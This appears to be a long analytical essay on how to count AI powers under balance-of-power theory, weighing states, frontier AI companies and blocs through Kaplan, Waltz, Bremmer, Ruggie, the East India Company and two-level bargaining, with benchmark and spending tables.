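# States, Companies or Blocs: Which Actors Count as AI Powers

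## Balance of power, poles and the candidates for the count

A balance of power exists when no actor can dominate the others, because the others can match it or combine against it. The term comes from the study of relations between states, and writers on technology policy now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence. Whether AI has such a balance depends partly on how many powers there are. People who agree on the facts about the industry can still arrive at different numbers, because they disagree about whether to count states, companies or blocs.

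The technology policy scholar Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. He reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how effectively the chips that train and run AI models work together, and China had 15 percent. Another reader could take those figures as evidence of a single dominant power. But Segal also describes the leading AI laboratories as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right, and the United States alone has at least five companies that could qualify. *AI Trends*, a page of charts from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, presents the same intelligence index by laboratory and by country, so the same models appear under two different lists of competitors.

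### Anarchy, units and poles

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states, not that there is chaos. A state whose neighbour invades has no police to call. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, describes what realists, who explain world politics by power and insecurity, think follows from this. States can't be sure of one another's intentions, so they watch one another's capabilities. They arm, and those too weak to defend themselves alone look for allies. Balancing means building up one's own strength, or allying with others, to stop another actor from becoming dominant.

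Motin borrows an example from the political scientist Randall Schweller. Three powers have nine, six and three points of strength. If the weakest joins the strongest and they carve up the middle one, the weakest ends with five points and faces a neighbour with thirteen. If it joins the middle power to carve up the strongest, it ends with six and faces a neighbour with twelve. Both outcomes leave the weakest exposed, but siding with the middle power is slightly better for it and much better for the middle power, so the two have a reason to ally.

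For much of European history, the balance of power was more advice than theory. According to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, a common view was that prudent sovereigns ought to pursue a balance to keep their own independence and save Europe from despotism. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, later argued that anarchy inclines states towards behaviour that produces balances over time, whether or not anyone aims for one.

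To count powers, a theorist must first choose a unit, the kind of actor (state, company or bloc) to be counted. A pole is a unit capable enough to count in describing the system's structure. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar. The usual test for states is their ability to fight a war. Motin uses John Mearsheimer's version, under which a great power must be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state, and must have nuclear weapons that would survive a nuclear strike. By this test, Motin finds three great powers today: the United States, China and Russia. He acknowledges that some scholars count only the first two, and that others think the United States is still the only one. Even scholars who count only states therefore disagree on the number. The test matters as much as the unit. Russia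 has the arsenal to pass Mearsheimer's test, but Segal names it neither among the dominant AI countries nor among the "middle AI powers" behind them.

The number of actors matters partly because it determines how many relationships can go wrong and how many alliances are possible. Two actors have one relationship between them, three have three, and five have ten. Morton Kaplan (1961) also argues in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* that individual decisions average out in a large society but not among a handful of major states. A single decision may therefore be decisive, and the loss of one important state can unsettle the whole system.

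### Kaplan's minimum of five

The best-known number comes from the American political scientist Kaplan, who held that a "balance of power" system needs at least five essential actors. This system is the first of six models of an international system in his book *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), and it roughly fits Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

In Kaplan's model, the major states survive because alliances are short-term and shift with their members' interests. This only works if there are enough states for a threatened one to find an ally. If two of three equal states team up, the third has no possible ally and cannot restore the balance. With five equal states, a would-be dominator with one ally still faces three others, and two of those can match the aggressors even if the third stays out.

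This argument is plausible, but Kaplan never proved it. He admitted in 1961 that no game model yet existed from which his conclusions followed. He and two colleagues had designed a simplified game for human players as a substitute, but had not yet used it systematically. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, later built a formal game and found instead that systems with any number of actors from two to five can be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. As Motin explains the three-actor case, C could not make up the difference if A absorbed B, so C has to rescue B. A expects this and leaves B alone.

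Motin himself doesn't think a system of three powers is safe. He argues that an isolated power can fall quickly if the other two agree, so any cooperation between two of them looks like a mortal threat to the third. He supports this with only three historical cases, one from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two from early medieval China, because clear examples are so rare. The disagreement is also partly about what "stable" means. Wagner treats peace as something beyond stability, while Motin counts major wars and explicitly sets stability aside. A system could keep all its members and still have major wars. So it seems best to read Kaplan's five as a condition for one particular kind of balance, which works through changing partners.

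A bigger problem is that Kaplan never explains how an actor becomes "essential", as the economist Kenneth Boulding pointed out in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a review of Kaplan's book. Boulding noted that Poland in the eighteenth century clearly did not qualify. Without a rule for which actors qualify, we can't check "at least five" against a real case, whether it involves states or AI companies.

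### Could five companies be enough?

The number of leading companies fits the model, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) making five, but the rest of the model fits them poorly.

Kaplan's actors are sovereign nations whose existence may be at stake in their rivalry and who sometimes seize what they want by force, which firms rarely do. Inside a nation, he says, relations are mostly "solidary" and political organisation is formal and durable. Five American labs operate inside a nation, under its courts and government, so the anarchy that is supposed to drive balancing is missing, or at least much weaker.

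Companies can also sign contracts with each other that a court will enforce, or merge outright, which Kaplan's states mostly can't do. Kaplan's mechanism needs alliances that members can leave, and Wagner found that a greater ability to make binding agreements, which might seem to help coalition builders, may reduce the stability of an international system. A permanent merger of two labs would remove both as possible partners for the others.

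Segal, by contrast, thinks the labs could set technical standards that constrain governments, or cut weaker states off from models and computing power in a dispute over tax. He also thinks that if they reached superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field), they could use it to seize power. If he is right, governments' authority over the labs is less secure than it looks on paper. What matters then is final authority, meaning the ability to settle a dispute with another actor against its will and enforce the result.

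Boulding drew an analogy between nations and firms, comparing Kaplan's international systems to types of market. A two-bloc world was like a duopoly and a single world state like a monopoly. In AI, firms are themselves candidates to be counted as powers, and five labs under one government may simply be an oligopoly, with no balance of power in Kaplan's sense.

### The candidates in 2026

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest engines of AI innovation. Money explains some of their influence. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

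The size of the American labs' lead depends on how it is measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's AI institute, gives scores from Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers and the models are rated much like chess players. In March 2026 four American companies were within 25 points of one another. By the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the stronger of two models 25 points apart only about 53 percent of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was 79 points behind the leader, so voters would prefer the leader's model about 61 percent of the time.

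In *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports that models from the Chinese labs Moonshot AI and Xiaomi were six points behind the leading model in April on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. A year earlier, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed by about 13 points.

| Lab | Country | Arena score, March 2026 (Stanford HAI) | Intelligence Index, April 2026 (Artificial Analysis) |
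|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1,503 | 57 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | 1,495 | – |
| Google | United States | 1,494 | 57 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1,481 | 60 |
| Alibaba | China | 1,449 | – |
| DeepSeek | China | 1,424 | 52 |
| Moonshot AI | China | – | 54 |
| Xiaomi | China | – | 54 |

A composite score can hide large differences on specific tasks. On a set of research-level physics problems, the three best Chinese models scored between 4 and 12 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27 percent. But the national groups also overlap. The research group Epoch AI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 149.7 on its own scale and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta at 148.9, both well below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9. On that evidence, the best Chinese lab was about level with one of the five American labs.

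In April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index. On October 27 Artificial Analysis launched a new version based mostly on private test data for the first time, so later scores are not comparable with April's. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat it on coding. Meta is not among the six companies that Stanford HAI named in Arena's top tier in March, so anyone counting companies would have to decide whether it is a pole or a lesser power. The Chinese scores above are older than the October ranking, and the present gap could be wider or narrower than April's.

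Europe is far behind the United States and China, having produced three notable models in 2024 to their forty and fifteen, by Segal's figures. Its best-known lab is the French company Mistral, but in April the ten highest-ranked open-weight models were all Chinese, and the two best from outside China came from the American companies Google and Nvidia. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope for an advantage in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres. He doubts that they can realistically become fully independent.

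Boulding also thought that a theory of international systems should start from whatever determines the size of the actors, because that settles how many there can be, and he criticized Kaplan for leaving it out. For AI, a likely determinant is the cost of computing power, energy and capital. Segal thinks that if those costs stay colossal and AI starts to speed up its own development, the middle powers may never catch up. That would push the number of powers down. Costs had not yet had this effect among companies in 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2026) saw no consolidation among the competing labs.

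### Three ways to count

Counting by company gives the longest list. The five American and four Chinese labs in the table already make nine, though a strict cut-off near the top might leave three. Counting by state gives two, or one if the American share of computing power is given enough weight. Counting by bloc, meaning a group of states that coordinate whether or not they decide as one, might put the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other, or count Europe separately.

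Counting by company assumes that a company can be a power, which Waltz denied, so it matters what an actor must have to qualify. Counting by state treats the United States as a unitary actor, with a single will and strategy whatever its internal divisions. Boulding mocked the habit of talking as if "large divine entities" called America or France acted out dramas of love and hatred, and it isn't obvious when treating a state this way is harmless. It is easier to defend if Washington has the final say over American labs. The same issue arises in China, where it involves Party control and state shareholdings. Nationalisation could settle it in either country.

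If the labs balance against one another, that counts in favour of treating them as separate powers, even if a government has authority over them. Motin does not call the European Union a pole because it has no armed forces and no unity of command, and a bloc of allied AI states might fail to qualify as one for a similar reason.

Even when the list of actors is settled, a simple count treats Meta and Anthropic as equals. An effective number corrects for this by giving the number of equal-sized actors that would be as concentrated as the actual, unequal ones. A single figure may not suit every purpose, because the list of actors that could fight a war with AI may differ from the list of those whose signatures a safety agreement requires.

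## What an actor must be to count as a power

Counting OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as three powers assumes that a company can be a power. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states were the right thing to count. He also said what would make him wrong, so his argument is a good place to start.

### Waltz's case for counting states

Waltz agreed that multinational companies are important and hard to regulate, but his claim was about structure, the arrangement of a system's parts that constrains what each part can do. In *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of the book, the political scientist John Ruggie (1983) explains that Waltz builds structure out of three things: the principle that orders the system, the functions of its units, and the distribution of capabilities among them. In international politics the ordering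 principle is anarchy. Functions don't distinguish one state from another, because where nobody can count on help, every state has to try to do the same jobs for itself. So once we know that the system is anarchic, we only need to describe the distribution of capabilities, which comes down to how many great powers there are.

Waltz begins his case for counting states and not companies with an analogy to markets. Economists describe a market by its major firms, so a market with three giants and two hundred tiny competitors is an oligopoly, whatever the tiny competitors do. Waltz describes international politics in the same way, by its major actors only. The influence of thousands of companies, churches and charities is therefore no objection to his view unless the objector shows that some of them are major actors.

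In the 1970s some critics argued that states were losing their central place because they could no longer control their surroundings and outside actors kept interfering in their affairs. Waltz found this ironic coming from people who admired economics. Firms can't control their markets either, and they merge, buy one another and put up with regulators, but economists still count them as market actors.

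Waltz's next premise is that states set the terms on which everyone else operates. A government may leave companies alone for decades while informal rules develop, but it can rewrite the rules when something important is at stake. He added that even weak states often obstruct strong corporations. His argument rests mostly on this premise, because the market analogy implies that we should count the major actors but doesn't identify them.

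Waltz ranks states by their combined scores on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Excelling at one of these does not make a state a great power, since a rich country with no army depends on someone else's protection and a heavily armed country with a failing economy will struggle to keep its army. Waltz gave no weights or formula for combining the scores. He thought the number of great powers was an empirical question and that "common sense can answer it". This is more guidance than Kaplan gave, who left "essential" actors undefined, but it still leaves room for argument about borderline cases.

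Finally, Waltz argued that states rarely die, while many firms do. He asked who would still be around in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson? He bet on the states. Almost half of those hundred years have passed, and each list has lost one member. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Massey Ferguson is now a tractor brand owned by another company. Eleven hand-picked names can't overturn a general claim about death rates, but they suggest that the very largest firms last longer than firms in general.

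The AI labs are much younger than Ford. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after its founding, and xAI, founded in 2023, is already part of SpaceX. So Waltz's point about survival applies fairly strongly to them. But if the important period in AI is the next ten years, an actor that survives for ten years is durable enough.

Waltz also wrote that we would need a theory that denies states their central role if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, and not just a few minor ones. He saw no sign of that in 1979. Google has more influence over world affairs than Portugal does, but to meet Waltz's test an AI lab would have to rival China or the United States, whose courts and regulators it has to obey.

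### Bremmer's technopolar world

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in "The Technopolar Moment" (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2021) that the largest technology companies are becoming powers. His *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021) describes the world as "Not unipolar, not bipolar, not multipolar, technopolar." Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) defines the term as an emerging order in which the largest technology companies rival states as the main players in international affairs. Under this definition, sovereignty and influence come from control over data, algorithms and servers, whereas older ideas of power stressed territory and military might. Bremmer and his colleagues thus propose a different list from Waltz's.

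In a passage reprinted in Democracy Digest's *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?*, Bremmer says these companies differ from earlier corporate giants because they created digital space, where they have the main influence and which governments "do not and cannot fully control". They also supply more and more of what a modern society needs to run, from payment systems to logistics. His main evidence was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer says that Congress and the courts could not respond, while Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used, all without any government telling them to. He also points out that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, first discovered and cut off Russian hackers who had broken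 into US government agencies.

In the same piece, Bremmer concedes that corporations are creations of the state, and that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace are all in places where governments can enforce laws. States have ways to control companies, and he thinks the open question is whether they are able and willing to use them.

The Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt replied in *Foreign Policy* that November. In the passages quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that every corporation depends on governments. States provide limited liability, legal personhood and American websites' legal protection for what their users post. In an emergency, people turn to the government and not to the head of Apple. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't get chips because a government had decided to block the sales.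 States also control the legitimate use of force. Matt Clifford's *The State vs Big Tech vs Blockchains* quotes Walt's shortest version of the argument, "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". Clifford adds that someone has to make semiconductors somewhere, and that states have so far been effective at controlling who gets them.

Daniel Drezner, in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, tested the technopolarity thesis against the news of 2022. Beijing had intervened in TikTok to stop its sale to an American company. Washington had imposed new limits on chip exports even though they hurt companies like Apple and Intel. Elon Musk, the obvious example of an independent technology baron, had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and was promising to follow the European Union's rules for it. Drezner concludes that we should not underestimate "the structural dependence of capital on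 the state". He grants that big companies have some effect of their own but objects to treating them like states.

The two sides chose examples of different kinds of power. Bremmer's companies act first and set the everyday rules, while Walt's and Drezner's governments step in later and override them. On Waltz's premise the override is what counts, and the later history of Bremmer's best example, the Twitter and Facebook bans on Trump, supports Waltz. The companies prevailed over a sitting president, but only temporarily. Twitter, under Musk, restored Trump's account in 2022, and Facebook followed in early 2023. In January 2025, with Trump back in office, Facebook's owner Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

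Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, is a harder example for Walt. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer 2025) recounts how Starlink kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion, and how Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian naval drone attack, even when the Pentagon pleaded Ukraine's case. A private citizen blocked a military operation in a war between states. But Musk said in 2023 that he would have switched coverage on if the president had ordered it. If so, Washington could have commanded him and chose not to.

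### The 2025 revision

In 2021 Bremmer imagined that companies might displace states, that states might fence off the internet in a technological cold war, or that technology firms might lead a new order. By 2025 none of these had happened, and he had changed his mind. Companies had become more powerful, especially through AI, which only a few of them could afford to develop. But governments had also regained power through export controls, subsidies and tariffs. Bremmer noted that AI, aerospace and quantum computing need state support to grow, unlike earlier internet platforms, so companies in these fields needed good relations with Washington.

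Some technology leaders responded by trying to capture the state. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, then ran a cost-cutting office with deep access to federal data while keeping control of his companies. Bremmer compares this to a leveraged buyout, and he argues that it reversed the usual relationship because policy now served the companies' goals. His *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* describes a world with "two poles of concentrated power", a "technopolar" United States and a China where the Communist Party controls the companies. Europe is caught between them because it has the regulations but not the companies.

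This revision matters a lot for counting powers, because Bremmer, who coined the word "technopolar," now counts two poles, and both are countries. Segal also calls the AI world bipolar. Bremmer still thinks companies have great influence, but he now places much of it within the American pole. Some of it also comes from the American state. He says foreign governments hesitate to crack down on American technology companies partly because they fear retaliation from Washington.

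He also warned that the partnership might fray, and it did within weeks. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and in June, after the two quarrelled in public, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts. The quarrel suggests that capturing a state gives a company less secure control than owning one would, because the company can lose its ally in the White House.

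### Ruggie's objection

Bremmer's "fusion" of state and company is hard to express in Waltz's terms, which distinguish units only by how capable they are. Ruggie saw the underlying difficulty in 1983. He agreed with Waltz that the system of states comes first so long as anarchy lasts, but he thought Waltz was wrong to drop the differentiation of units. Waltz had taken "differentiation" to mean whether units do different jobs, while Ruggie thought it meant the basis on which units are separated from one another.

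Ruggie's example is medieval Europe. It was an anarchy by Waltz's own account, since neither the pope nor the emperor ruled everyone. Yet it worked very differently from the Europe of sovereign states that followed, and differences in strength don't explain why. Medieval authority overlapped, which Ruggie shows with an illustration from the historian Joseph Strayer. On a single day, a French king might write to the count of Flanders, who was his vassal and hard to control; to the count of Luxembourg, who belonged to the Empire but drew a yearly French pension; and to the king of Sicily, who was sovereign in his own land and also a member of the French royal family. There is no clear answer to which of these men belonged to France, because exclusive territories with clear borders came later.

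Membership in the international system was just as unclear. Cities, trade associations, commercial leagues and even universities were legitimate political actors for some purposes. A ruler might grant or deny any of them the right to send an ambassador, depending on their social status and the business at hand. So in some past international systems, something like a company could take part in some affairs but not others.

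Ruggie compares modern sovereignty to private property. A state is sovereign because it has the right to exclude other authorities from its territory, much as owning a field means being able to keep others off it. The comparison can also support Waltz. Some writers had argued that sovereignty was becoming irrelevant because states now affected one another so much. Ruggie answered that governments constantly interfere with private property, yet nobody thinks property has become irrelevant. Similarly, a company can greatly influence a government without ending that government's sovereignty.

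Waltz's way of counting could fail in two ways. Labs could become as capable as great powers, which is his own exception. Or authority could start to overlap again, so that there is no single correct number of units, even though no lab is nearly as strong as China. Google DeepMind, based in London with an American owner, answers to two governments, as multinational companies have long done, but each government still has the last word on its own territory. Signs of Ruggie's kind of change would be more unusual, such as a lab with legal authority that a state could not take back.

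### How the labs score on Waltz's list

The labs have almost nothing that counts as population or territory. Their employees can resign and their users can switch to a competitor, and a lab can neither tax nor conscript them. Their data centres are on land governed by states, as Bremmer concedes.

AI depends most on chips, electricity and skilled people. Labs buy or rent the first two, and a government can interrupt the supply, as happened to Huawei. Skilled people are harder for a government to seize, but labs don't own them either. Segal says the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers and China trains close to half of the top tier. A government could change who is available to every lab in the country by changing its visa rules.

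The labs have no armed forces. Their models have military uses, and according to Segal, Anthropic's model Claude supported American operations in Iran. But the United States carried out those operations, and Anthropic could not have launched them. A lab that supplies an army is a contractor, which can be very important without being a great power.

The leading labs are harder to judge on political stability and competence. Segal thinks that they understand their own technology better than regulators do, and that governments may be unprepared for dramatic breakthroughs. That gives the labs an advantage in competence, but their stability is weaker. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. It was not obvious at the time that OpenAI would survive, whereas a state normally continues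 when its government falls.

That leaves economic capability, where the labs and their backers do best.

### Spending like a great power

In October 2026, *Fortune* reported in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." how much the largest American technology companies planned to spend that year on capital projects, now mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The table lists those plans alongside 2024 military budgets estimated by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

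| Spender | What the money is for | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Military, 2024 | 997 |
| China | Military, 2024 | 314 |
| Amazon | Capital projects, 2026 | about 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Capital projects, 2026 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft | Capital projects, 2026 | about 170 |
| Russia | Military, 2024 | 149 |
| Meta | Capital projects, 2026 | up to 145 |
| Germany | Military, 2024 | 88 |
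| India | Military, 2024 | 86 |
| United Kingdom | Military, 2024 | 82 |

Three of the four companies plan to spend more than Russia spent on its armed forces while at war. Together the four plan to spend about $740 billion, more than twice China's military budget. The company and military figures are for different years, and many governments have raised their military budgets since 2024, but adjusting for this wouldn't change the comparison much. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who in February 2026 thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research and development budgets of nearly every country. Those budgets are easier to exceed, since research is only a small part of what most countries spend on their armed forces.

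The table does not rank powers. A military budget pays for people who will use force on orders. Capital spending pays for buildings and machines, which a government can inspect, tax, cut off from the electricity grid or seize. The company can't defend them itself and would have to rely on the police.

States can also compel people to fund them through taxes, whereas companies depend on customers and investors, who can change their minds. If investors decided next year that AI was a bad bet, companies' AI budgets would shrink quickly. A government at war can keep spending long after creditors become reluctant to lend.

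The big spenders and the frontier labs also only partly overlap. Amazon and Microsoft are at or near the top of the table mainly because they own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies like these, so each depends on its suppliers as well as on a government. Of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, only Google has both a leading model and a budget of this size.

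Still, the spending buys something that governments want and can't easily make for themselves. That gives the companies bargaining power, which Waltz's list may understate. Waltz assumed that no single strength could stand in for the others, and he thought that even nuclear weapons had not lifted smaller states into the top rank. In Segal's scenario, one strength would produce the rest, because a lab reaches superintelligence and uses it for cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. People who laugh at the idea of a company as a great power and people who worry about it probably disagree mainly about whether AI can do that. A lab would need a lead big enough to convert into other kinds of power before its rivals caught up or a government stepped in. In March 2026 four American companies were nearly level on Arena, so at least among released models no lab had such a lead.

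### The East India Company

The English East India Company suggests that a company can be a power. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and in 1661 Charles II let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1765, after its army had won control of Bengal, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the right to collect the province's revenues. By then it had territory, taxes, soldiers and diplomats. Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) quotes the politician Thomas Macaulay, who marvelled in 1833 that a "joint stock society of traders" governed more people, had a larger net revenue and commanded a larger army than the British executive managed directly.

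Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call such bodies "company-states", meaning for-profit trading firms whose founding charters gave them sovereign powers to wage war, make peace and rule. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that the Dutch and English companies were crucial in turning separate regional systems into a single global one. Reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books, the historian Linda Colley notes that it gives long historical context for questions about companies like Huawei, which has investments in more than 170 countries.

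According to Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman argue that a company could be so much like a state because rulers created company-states before people divided public from private affairs as we do. This fits Ruggie's account of patchwork authority, except that Ruggie associates the patchwork with the Middle Ages, and the English company was at its height in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Sovereign states and company-states coexisted for a long time.

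Bremmer contrasts today's technology companies with the East India Company. He says companies like the latter worked in physical space and through governments, so governments stayed at least nominally in control, whereas today's technology companies rule a space they made themselves. But most of the items on Waltz's list belong to physical space.

The East India Company could conquer a province and tax it, which no AI lab can do. Its officials in Calcutta also often settled matters before anyone in London knew of them. Orders from London took months to arrive by sea, whereas Washington can reach an AI lab by phone.

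Even so, the company lost its independence while its army was growing. In 1772 it ran short of money and asked the government for a loan. Parliament agreed, and in the Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general for Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on government and revenue. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control to supervise the company's civil, military and revenue affairs. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether from 1834. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army, and the company dissolved in 1874.

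When Macaulay marvelled at the company's army, a government board had already been supervising the company for almost fifty years. The company never used its soldiers against London. Its directors, shareholders and legal existence were all in Britain, and Parliament could change its charter at each renewal. Other actors also stopped dealing with company-states as they once had. In its review of *Outsourcing Empire*, the Independent Institute stresses that a universal system of international law centred on states displaced the companies' individual arrangements with local rulers.

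The East India Company is good evidence that a firm can meet most of Waltz's criteria for a great power and still be subject to a state. It is weaker evidence that AI labs will also come under state control, because Parliament was taking over armies and tax offices, which it already knew how to run. A government that took over a lab would need researchers who understand the models, and they could leave.

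### Four tests

These cases suggest four things to look for in a candidate power.

**Final authority** is the last word in a dispute. Great powers lack it over one another, so the test is whether anyone has it over the candidate. Waltz wrote that a sovereign state "decides for itself how it will cope with its internal and external problems", so a candidate can face heavy pressure and still pass. The East India Company passed for a time in Bengal but failed in London. The best evidence comes from real disputes, followed long enough to see whether the loser later got its way, as Trump did with Facebook. Legal powers that a government has never used are weaker evidence, so the 2026 clashes between Washington and the labs are especially informative.

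Waltz's test for a power is all-round capability, compared with that of the great powers. For AI, it makes sense to look closely at chips, electricity and skilled people. Strong models alone don't make a lab a power unless it can use them to gain the other capabilities.

An actor has **a strategy of its own** if it chooses its goals and can pursue them when its government would prefer something else. Bremmer distinguishes globalist companies, which want states to leave them alone, from nationalist ones, which ultimately serve their home states, and techno-utopian ones, whose founders hope to replace states. A nationalist company can be very large and still have no strategy of its own. The test also determines which organisation to examine. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the candidate is Alphabet.

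**Recognition** means that others deal with the actor as a party in its own right and hold the actor, rather than its government, to its agreements. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments in their own names, while governments signed a separate declaration. Eurasia Group wants to give major technology firms a formal role in making rules for AI. As in Ruggie's account of medieval Europe, an actor may be recognized on some matters and not on others, so this test is the easiest of the four for a lab to pass. It is also the weakest sign of power, since governments may negotiate with a company because it is useful to them.

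If a government has final authority over a lab, or the lab has no strategy of its own, the lab belongs inside that government's entry. Otherwise it is a separate unit, and its all-round capability determines whether it is also a pole. The recognition test matters most when the count is meant to decide who should sign an agreement.

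## When a divided state can be treated as one actor

Putting a lab inside its government's entry assumes that the government is one actor, and Washington often doesn't look like one. Its agencies compete, Congress blocks presidents, and courts overrule both. International relations scholars have debated for decades how much this matters. Nearly all their examples involve governments divided over how to use their own armies and money, whereas private firms own most American AI capability.

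### Waltz's simplification

In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) assumes that states are unitary actors whose only motive is to survive. He didn't think real states were like this. He took his model from economics, which assumes that firms maximise profits and ignores what goes on inside them. An economist can explain why rival car makers cut their prices in the same month without knowing about conflicts between the engineers and accountants at one of them.

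*Realism*, a Pearson textbook chapter by Paul Viotti and Mark Kauppi, describes the assumption that a state acts as one as "neither true nor false", only more or less useful for deriving testable hypotheses. According to the chapter, realists expect it to be useful on security questions because higher authorities step in and impose a single policy when the stakes are high, even though officials and private groups may get round the government's policy on minor issues.

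Waltz used the assumption only to explain why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their internal differences. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had very different governments, but both gathered allies and built thousands of nuclear warheads. Waltz left theories of foreign policy to explain why similarly placed states behave differently. He conceded that his theory explains a state's behaviour only "when external pressures dominate the internal disposition of states, which seldom happens".

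This concession matters more when there are few powers. In a perfectly competitive market, Waltz says, a firm must do what its situation requires, so an economist can predict its behaviour without studying the firm. A few large firms have more freedom to choose, and economists can say useful things about them but "nothing for sure". Waltz had this second kind of market in mind. If AI has only two or three powers, each has considerable freedom, and its internal politics will affect how it uses that freedom.

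A divided state still counts as one power as long as whoever wins its internal disputes can use the state's capabilities, even if its policy changes every week. The classic objections to treating states as unitary actors therefore matter less for counting powers than for predicting what they will do.

### Allison's missile crisis

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the 1962 Cuban missile crisis using three models. The rational-actor model treats the United States as a single actor that weighs its options and picks a naval blockade, because a blockade is firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an air strike, and leaves the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

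In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow routines. This explains actions that would make little sense if one person had planned them. The Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but its crews left the launch sites uncamouflaged and laid them out in the same pattern they used at home, so American analysts recognised them in aerial photographs. Allison attributes part of a ten-day American delay in photographing western Cuba to a dispute over whether the Air Force or the CIA should fly the plane.

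In the governmental-politics model, policy results from bargaining among individuals with different jobs and interests. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike, while Robert Kennedy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pushed for the blockade. Nobody would have predicted the result from the American interest alone.

In a 1972 reply to Allison, Stephen Krasner pointed out that the president appoints most of the officials involved in a decision and chooses whose advice to hear. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Joint Chiefs lost the argument and the Navy carried out the blockade. Waltz's answer to Allison is that no realist would leave domestic facts out of an account of a foreign policy decision, which is what Allison was explaining.

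Both replies seem right, though the routines were still dangerous. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow, which could have started a war. But a historian who accepts everything in Allison's book would still count two superpowers in 1962.

### Putnam's two tables

Robert Putnam's "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988) describes a leader who negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose consent the leader needs at home. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this consent a "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

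Suppose two countries are negotiating how many days a year inspectors may spend in each other's AI data centres. Country A's leader would accept anything from 10 to 60 days, and country B's leader anything from 30 to 90. Political scientists call someone whose agreement is needed to change policy a "veto player". Adding veto players in country A can narrow the range it would accept, but cannot widen it.

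| Who has to agree in country A | What the added player accepts | Deals that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | – | 30 to 60 days |
| The leader and the legislature | 10 to 40 days | 30 to 40 days |
| The leader, the legislature and the military | 0 to 25 days | None |

Both leaders want a deal, but none is possible with three players in country A. An extra veto player can also help its own side. If A's leader wants as few inspections as possible, a legislature that refuses more than 40 days helps, because B can't push A to 50.

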